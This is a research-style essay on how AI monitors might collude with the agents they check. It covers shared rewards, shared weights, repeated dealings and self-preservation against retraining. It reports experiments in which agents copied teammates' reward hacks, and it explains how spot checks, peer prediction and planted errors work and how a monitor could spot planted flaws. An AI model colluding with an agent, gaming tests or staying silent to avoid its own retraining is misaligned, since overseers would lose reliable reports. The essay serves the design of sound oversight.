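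4. The client calls in the third party, which finds that both clouds cheated in the main contract.
5. The client makes up the follower's losses and adds a reward.

The follower honored the secret contract, so it keeps the bribe and its second deposit. It makes $210, compared with $140 if it had stayed quiet. The ringleader loses $440. The client pays only $100 overall for a correct answer, because the clouds' lost deposits cover the rest. A cloud that falsely reports collusion loses $250.

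A ringleader that works this out will expect any follower to report it, so it never proposes the deal. Both clouds then compute honestly, and the client never has to call the third party or pay the reward. Dong and colleagues prove that this is the only stable outcome if both clouds are rational.

The proof needs strong assumptions:

- Each cloud cares only about its own profit, is neutral about risk and thinks through every possible outcome.
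- The task has one correct answer, and nobody can easily guess it.
- A trusted third party can repeat the work.
- No money comes in from outside, for example from a rival who wants the client to get a wrong answer.

Each deposit must also be more than twice the fee for the job, because the third party has to cost more than hiring both clouds. Otherwise the client would simply use the third party. The proof covers only a secret contract that punishes a cloud for the answer it sends. If the clouds could also fine the follower whenever the client disputed matching answers, reporting might no longer be profitable.

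Dong and colleagues ran the contracts on the Ethereum network for less than $1 each in transaction fees. The test showed that the contracts work as software, but not whether real companies would behave as the theory predicts.

### When no money changes hands

AI agents usually have no money to pay one another, but a monitor can gain from an agent's success in other ways.

The simplest route to collusion is a shared reward. Suppose a company trains a coding agent and its reviewer as a team, and finished code earns the team 10 points, half of them for the reviewer. The reviewer loses 5 points if its objection stops the code, so it will stay quiet unless it earns more than 5 for objecting. The two exchange no bribe, and reading their messages would reveal nothing. The designer can solve this problem directly by rewarding the reviewer only for correct reviews. A zero-sum debate also prevents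 bribery, because the reviewer would lose as much by staying quiet as the agent would gain, so the agent could not profit from any bribe large enough to persuade it.

Shared weights are harder to deal with. If developers respond to a report by retraining the model, a monitor that reports a copy of itself exposes itself to retraining too. It is unclear whether current models would act to avoid this. A model that optimizes only for its score on the present task wouldn't. If the monitor did, replacing it with another copy wouldn't help. Dong and colleagues' reward for betrayal would also be much less effective, because it works by protecting the cloud provider that reports and punishing the other, and developers can't retrain one agent and spare the other if both run on the same model.

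Different models may also want the same result. Suppose the agent and the monitor both want a project to go ahead, and the monitor finds a flaw that would stop it. The monitor then has a reason to keep quiet even if the agent offers nothing and doesn't know the flaw exists. A higher R helps only if the monitor values reward more than the project, and otherwise deposits have little effect. Designers could still lower B by limiting what a project can do before a human approves it. They could also choose a monitor with different aims, if they could reliably find out its aims.

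Finally, agents that take turns checking each other can agree to overlook each other's mistakes. Suppose a monitor would earn $2,000 for reporting an agent, but the agent would then stop overlooking the monitor's own mistakes, and that leniency saves the monitor $500 per task. The monitor gains more by staying silent if it expects more than four further tasks with the same partner. Tirole thought that colluders enforced their agreements mainly through repeated dealings. The agent usually knows what the monitor saw, so it can tell whether the monitor kept the bargain, though the principal often can't.

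This is an argument for short relationships. Tirole gives the examples of outside consultants, French civil servants who move between organisations, and journals that hide referees' names from authors. Designers of AI systems could similarly pair agents and monitors at random, hide their identities and erase their memories between tasks. But a monitor that has seen an agent's earlier work may be better at spotting problems in the next piece. These measures also may not work on copies of the same AI system that are lenient towards one another as a general policy, since each could rely on the next copy to return the favour.

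Another of Tirole's remedies is to give the supervisor less discretion. A factory may forbid foremen to approve absences, even though they know best which excuses are true, because it can easily check whether a foreman followed the rule. An AI system could likewise refer every output that moves money to a human, regardless of the monitor's assessment. This works whether the monitor would collude for reward, out of loyalty or in pursuit of a shared aim, but it discards the monitor's information about which outputs need attention.

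### What AI agents have done

There is little direct evidence on whether AI monitors shield the agents they check. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to do so. In rare cases during training, it did try to game its grading. The sabotage result is reassuring about agents that might attack their monitors, but it is weaker evidence about monitors that might go easy on agents, because that requires no sabotage.

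Agents pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade them to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

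This looks like imitation. The agents weren't checking one another, and a cheater gained nothing when a teammate copied it. When the cheater recommended its method in the team chat, the others cheated no more often than before (53 of 84, compared with 54 of 84). The official label had a much larger effect. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, and Vaid suggests they treated it as permission. The record also gave them working code for a test they couldn't pass honestly, which may be why many copied even cheats marked as rejected.

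Imitation can still undermine a system in which agents are supposed to report one another. Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and none of the work carried an acceptance label. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. If neighbours had also monitored one another, many would have been judging a method they had just used themselves.

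One of Vaid's experiments included a monitor, a reviewer that ran on the same model as the workers, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. So shared weights alone didn't make it lenient, at least on a clear violation of a written rule. But the reviewer had no stake in the workers' success, so the simple condition also predicts an honest report. A better test of collusion would give the reviewer a growing share of the team's reward and measure whether it approved more cheats. The reviewer's strictness also didn't stop the cheating. Of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record, 59 went on to cheat.

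Some models do report problems when others cheat. In 84 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. These reports were about the task, however, and the experiment didn't test whether Claude would name the teammate. The difference between models may depend on the setting. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid also cites Paglieri and colleagues, who observed agents in a research team that reported a cheat to the others but lacked the tools to stop it from spreading.

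Vaid tested the effect of such reports by planting warnings from an honest agent. A chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. In another experiment, in which one cheater was visible, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A note in the shared record had almost no effect.

The warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted the cheat. With the same warning in view, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when the record marked it as accepted. Vaid recommends getting warnings to the team before the system accepts any work, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. In a separate experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

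## Random checks and planted errors

When review depends on an objection or a disagreement, the parties can prevent it by keeping quiet. A spot check is a review of an output chosen at random, whether or not anyone objected to it. It goes ahead even if both sides would rather not have a ruling, as a German leading decision does.

Spot checks also find errors that nobody is hiding, such as those that two models share. A judge who reviews one output in ten will see about a tenth of these errors and can use that sample to estimate how common they are.

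### The rate that deters

Suppose an agent gains g by passing off a bad output that nobody checks, and loses F if a judge checks it. If the judge checks a share q of outputs at random, the agent expects to make (1 − q)g − qF from each bad one. This is zero or less when

q ≥ g/(g + F).

If g is 1 and F is 9, the judge has to check 10% of outputs. Raising F to 99 lowers the rate to 1%.

If the judge reviews only the outputs that someone objects to, the parties control q. Once they agree not to object, q is zero and the agent makes g every time, however large F is. With random checks, by contrast, a harsher penalty lets the judge check less.

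The formula assumes that the agent can't predict which outputs the judge will check and that it responds to the expected loss. Two models with a shared blind spot don't respond to that loss, so a spot check can find their mistakes but not deter them. Random checking is also an inefficient way to find honest mistakes. In Nguyen and colleagues' medical study, random selection would have shown doctors less than half as many errors as selection by disagreement in the first votes.

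### Paying reviewers to agree

Spot checks need a judge who can find the right answer, and finding it may be expensive. Peer prediction is meant to work without such a judge, by paying reviewers according to how their reports relate to each other's. The idea is that people who look carefully at the same thing tend to report the same thing.

Suppose two students grade essays as good or bad. Half the essays are good, half are long, and length has nothing to do with quality. Reading an essay costs a student $1 of effort and leads to the right grade 80% of the time. Each student earns $10 when their grades match. If both students read, their grades match 68% of the time, so each makes $5.80 per essay after effort. But they could skip the reading and call every long essay good and every short one bad.

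| One student's profit per essay | The other student reads | The other student goes by length |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | $5.80 | $4.00 |
| Goes by length | $5.00 | $10.00 |

Each student does best by doing what they expect the other to do, whether that is reading or going by length. Both earn more if they both go by length, and they can end up doing so without talking to each other, as long as each guesses that the other will go by length.

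Some schemes reward students only for agreeing more often than chance would produce, given how often each student uses each grade. Two students who call everything good then earn nothing, because chance alone would make them match every time. But these schemes don't stop students from grading by length. Students who do so agree 50 percentage points more often than chance, compared with 18 for students who read the work.

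Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is general. Their proof covers payment rules that work for any group of three or more reviewers and don't require the designer to know in advance how the reviewers' observations are distributed. If such a rule uses only the reviewers' reports, then in some situations every reviewer earns more by reporting a signal that takes little effort to observe, such as length, than by doing the work. This is because the rule can't distinguish the signal the designer wants from any other signal the reviewers share. The evidence from people is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative reports.

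### Adding spot checks to peer comparison

One possible remedy is to combine the two methods. A trusted grader checks some of the reports, and peer comparison sets the pay for the rest. Gao and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that pays reviewers for matching the trusted grade when there is a check and a flat amount when there isn't. They proved that the simpler rule needs no more checks than the combination, under these conditions:

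- The payments are fixed in advance, and a reviewer who knew a check was coming would prefer to do the work.
- If the work cost nothing and nobody checked, reporting the cheap signal would still be a stable outcome, and a better one for the reviewers than honest reporting.

The second condition held, under mild assumptions, for every peer prediction rule of this general kind that they knew of.

The essay example shows why. Suppose a trusted grader who is always right checks some essays, and a student earns $10 for matching the trusted grade. A student who has read the essay expects $8 from a check, and one who went by length expects $5. Reading costs $1 and earns $3 more if there is a check. With flat pay for unchecked essays, students will read as long as the chance of a check is at least one in three, whatever the other student does. With peer comparison for unchecked essays, both students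 would earn more by going by length until the check rate reached about 68%, because the peer payments reward them for doing so.

*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) shows that a judge can save more time by letting the check rate depend on the grade a student reports. In its model, students earn a reward only when a check confirms their grade. Suppose the reward is worth ten times the effort of reading an essay, one essay in five is bad, and nobody who reads an essay makes a mistake. With a single rate, the judge must check 50% of the essays to give students a reason to read them. With separate rates, the judge can check half of the "bad" grades and an eighth of the "good" ones, which means reading only 20% of the essays. The judge still has to check some "good" grades, because otherwise students would earn more by calling every essay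 bad without reading it.

### The case for peer prediction

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, argue that the result of Gao and colleagues depends on three restrictive assumptions. The first is that reviewers are paid separately for each item, although a tournament that pays them by rank can often get more effort for the same money. The second is that the payments are fixed, although a larger reward for passing a check would reduce the number of checks needed, as a larger F does. The third is that all reviewers who skip the work see exactly the same low-effort signal.

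One paper proposes rating each peer prediction rule by its spot check equivalence, the share of tasks that a judge would have to check to motivate reviewers equally well. In simulations with 50 reviewers and 500 tasks, paying reviewers for simple agreement worked better than spot-checking 60% of the tasks when the aim was a moderately high level of effort. Peer prediction did much worse when everyone was making little effort, because agreement with a careless reviewer is mostly luck.

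But the simulations don't resolve the objection about signals that take little effort to judge. In them, a reviewer who makes no effort reports at random, so two such reviewers rarely agree. If both could see how long an essay was, simple agreement, one of the best rules in the simulation, would pay them in full for judging by length alone. Xu and colleagues accept that such signals may be a serious problem in practice. For example, people hired to label AI answers can judge how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true.

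They also describe a rule designed in 2018 to resist signals that take little effort to observe. It pays careful reviewers for correctly predicting what careless ones will report. The rule assumes that careful reviewers also know what the careless ones see. This is reasonable for a signal like an essay's length, since anyone who has read the essay knows roughly how long it is.

### Scoring language models against one another

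*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question, and a small model, the expert, scores them. The expert estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without seeing a second model's answer and then after seeing it. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. For example, an answer that raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40% scores log 4, and one that leaves the estimate unchanged scores zero.

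In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

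In separate tests, AI judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest models from deceptive ones 5 to 20 times the judges' size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the expert. This is promising for oversight, where the judge is usually weaker than the model it reviews.

But only one of the four models that supplied answers in the training experiment was told to deceive, so honest answers could be compared with other honest answers. Qiu and colleagues note that their theorems cover a single model deceiving alone, not several colluding. A model's score depends on how well its answers predict the other models' answers, so a mistake they all share could score well.

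*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) scores models by how much information one model's answers carry about another's. The paper proves that a model can't score higher than it would by answering truthfully when the other model is truthful. The same proof implies that a model that consistently swaps "true" and "false" scores just as well, so the designer would need at least a few known answers to distinguish it from a truthful model.

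### Why checkers stop looking

A bounty for finding errors doesn't work well when errors are rare. Suppose checking an output costs a reviewer $1 and finding an error pays $50. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 2% of outputs are wrong. If the checks deter cheating so well that the error rate falls below 2%, reviewers will stop checking, and cheating will become worthwhile again.

This is the verifier's dilemma. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves that no payment rule can avoid it if reviewers can only report "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking costs something. Under these conditions, no outcome in which the worker is always honest and the reviewers always check is stable. At best, the worker is honest some of the time and the reviewers check some of the time. The paper cites opML, a system for checking AI computations on a blockchain, where cheating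 settles at a constant rate.

The reviewers in this case keep quiet to save effort, not to avoid a ruling. But a judge who waits for objections won't see the errors either way.

Rewarding student reviewers for agreeing with a trusted judge doesn't ensure that they read the essays. If 1% of essays are bad, a student who calls them all good without reading them is right 99% of the time. In Zarkoob and colleagues' model, even if the judge checked every essay and students who read the essays made no mistakes, the reward would have to be worth at least 100 times the effort of reading to make reading worthwhile.

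### Truebit's planted errors

One solution is to make sure there are always some errors to find. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) propose this in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* for Truebit, a system in which strangers do computations for pay on the Ethereum blockchain. They considered paying people to check the results, but nobody could tell whether the checkers had done the work. A bounty alone would fail because of the verifier's dilemma. Truebit therefore offers a bounty and makes the people who do the computations, called solvers, occasionally submit a wrong answer.

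1. A lottery picks a solver, who has already committed to a secret random number.
2. The solver does the computation and commits to two answers, one right and one wrong, in a scrambled form that other people can't read.
3. A public random number appears. Combined with the secret number, it tells the solver which answer to put forward. Nobody else knows.
4. The reviewers, called verifiers, decide whether to challenge the answer.
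5. The solver reveals the secret number. If the error was planted, the verifiers who challenged it win a jackpot, and the solver hands over the right answer.

If a verifier challenges an answer that the solver presented as correct, the two play a game that narrows their dispute to one step of the computation, much as an AI debate narrows to one claim. Ethereum's computers check that step, and the loser forfeits a deposit.

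Planted errors are expensive. Truebit was to plant an error in about one of every thousand tasks, so if checking a task costs $1, the jackpot has to be worth at least $1,000. Clients pay for this through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500 to 5,000% of the cost of the computation. For that money, a client could pay 5 to 50 other people to repeat the work, though some of them might copy each other's answers.

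The jackpots also attract fraud. Each extra challenge to the same planted error halves the payout, so an attacker who finds one can challenge it a hundred times under different names and reduce the jackpot to almost nothing. The other verifiers may then give up because they can't rely on getting paid, and the attacker can submit a false answer that nobody checks. As a defence, Teutsch and Reitwießner have verifiers choose tasks at random. If tasks get five honest verifiers on average, the chance that a particular task gets none is below 1%.

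*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing the planted errors and jackpots with a rule that every chosen solver must submit an answer, so nobody can stay silent to save effort. The rule would work less well for copies of one AI model, which could all do the computation and submit the same wrong answer.

For systems with no trusted judge, Zhao and colleagues keep the planted items but set payments by comparing verifiers with one another. The planted items ensure that verifiers always have something to look for, and the payment rule ensures that a verifier who doesn't check can't expect to profit as long as the others are honest.

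### Claims accepted unless challenged

Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, uses a system run by UMA to decide who has won. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) explains that the proposal counts as correct by default if nobody disputes it within a set period. The first dispute usually leads to a new proposal, and if somebody disputes that too, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote on the answer.

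Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes through November 2025, a rate of about 1%. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026), which counts markets instead of proposals, also puts the disputed share below 1%. UMA says 2% of all the claims it handles are disputed, but that more than 80% of these disputes are about whether someone proposed an outcome too early. It estimates that only about 0.4% of claims are disputed over their accuracy.

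The Defiant (2026) reported more than 1,150 disputed Polymarket markets so far in 2026, already more than in all of 2025.

A low dispute rate could mean that nearly all the proposals are true or that few people check them. In Nechepurenko's data, 2.6% of first proposals drew a dispute on one older version of Polymarket's software, compared with 0.3% on the newest. Better proposers may partly explain the lower rate, because the newest version works with a system that lets Polymarket restrict who can make proposals. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) reports that the proposers who qualified for the approved list had been right 99.7% of the time over three months, compared with 85.8% for everyone else.

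UMA doesn't explain how it measured accuracy. If it compared proposals with the final outcomes, it counted undisputed false proposals as accurate. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* reports a case from July 2025 in which a baseball market paid out to the wrong team, which UMA blamed on a technical glitch and the lack of a dispute.

A random sample of undisputed outcomes would help settle the question. If a reliable judge reviewed 1,000 of them and found no errors, the true error rate would very probably be below 0.3%.

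Polymarket should be one of the easier cases for this kind of system, because anyone who has bet on the right outcome loses money if a false one stands. Few AI outputs have a reader with such a strong reason to object. Teutsch and Reitwießner considered relying on interested parties to check Truebit's answers, but pointed out that people who weren't around to challenge an answer may later depend on it.

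### Weak judges and rare disasters

The deterrence formula assumes that the judge recognises every bad output. If the judge catches only a share a of those it checks, the required rate rises to

q ≥ g/(a(g + F)).

With the earlier figures, a judge who catches half of the bad outputs they check has to check 20% of all outputs to deter the agent, instead of 10%. A judge who catches one in ten has to check every output, and a judge who catches fewer can't deter the agent even by checking them all.

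Noise also makes it harder to keep reviewers working. Suppose half the essays are bad and the reward for matching the judge is worth ten times the effort of reading. In Zarkoob and colleagues' model, the judge then has to check 20% of essays if neither the judge nor the student reviewers make mistakes, and 56% if each of them is right 80% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, even checking every essay is not enough.

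Judges can also have a stake in the outcome. The Defiant cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found that about a fifth of Polymarket disputes had at least one voter with a financial stake in the result. In most disputes, the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes. Random checks decided by such votes would send more cases to the same judges without improving their decisions.

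Rare disasters are a problem even for a perfect judge. If the judge checks 10% of outputs, an agent that causes harm only once has a 90% chance of getting past the checks. The agent would have to produce about 22 bad outputs for the judge to have a 90% chance of catching at least one. The threat of a penalty may not help either, because the gain from one large theft could be far greater than any penalty. If the gain g is 1,000 and the penalty F is 9, the judge has to check more than 99% of outputs to deter the theft. The judge has to review every irreversible action in advance.

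Planted errors can help measure how well a monitor detects rare problems, but only if it can't tell them from real ones. Truebit can hide the difference by keeping the answers scrambled until the verifiers have made their decisions, but an AI monitor usually has to read the output itself. If it can recognise the planted flaws, it can score perfectly on them and still let real flaws through. Designers also can't plant kinds of flaws they don't know about. They need to track every flaw they plant so that they can remove the ones the monitor misses before anyone relies on the output.
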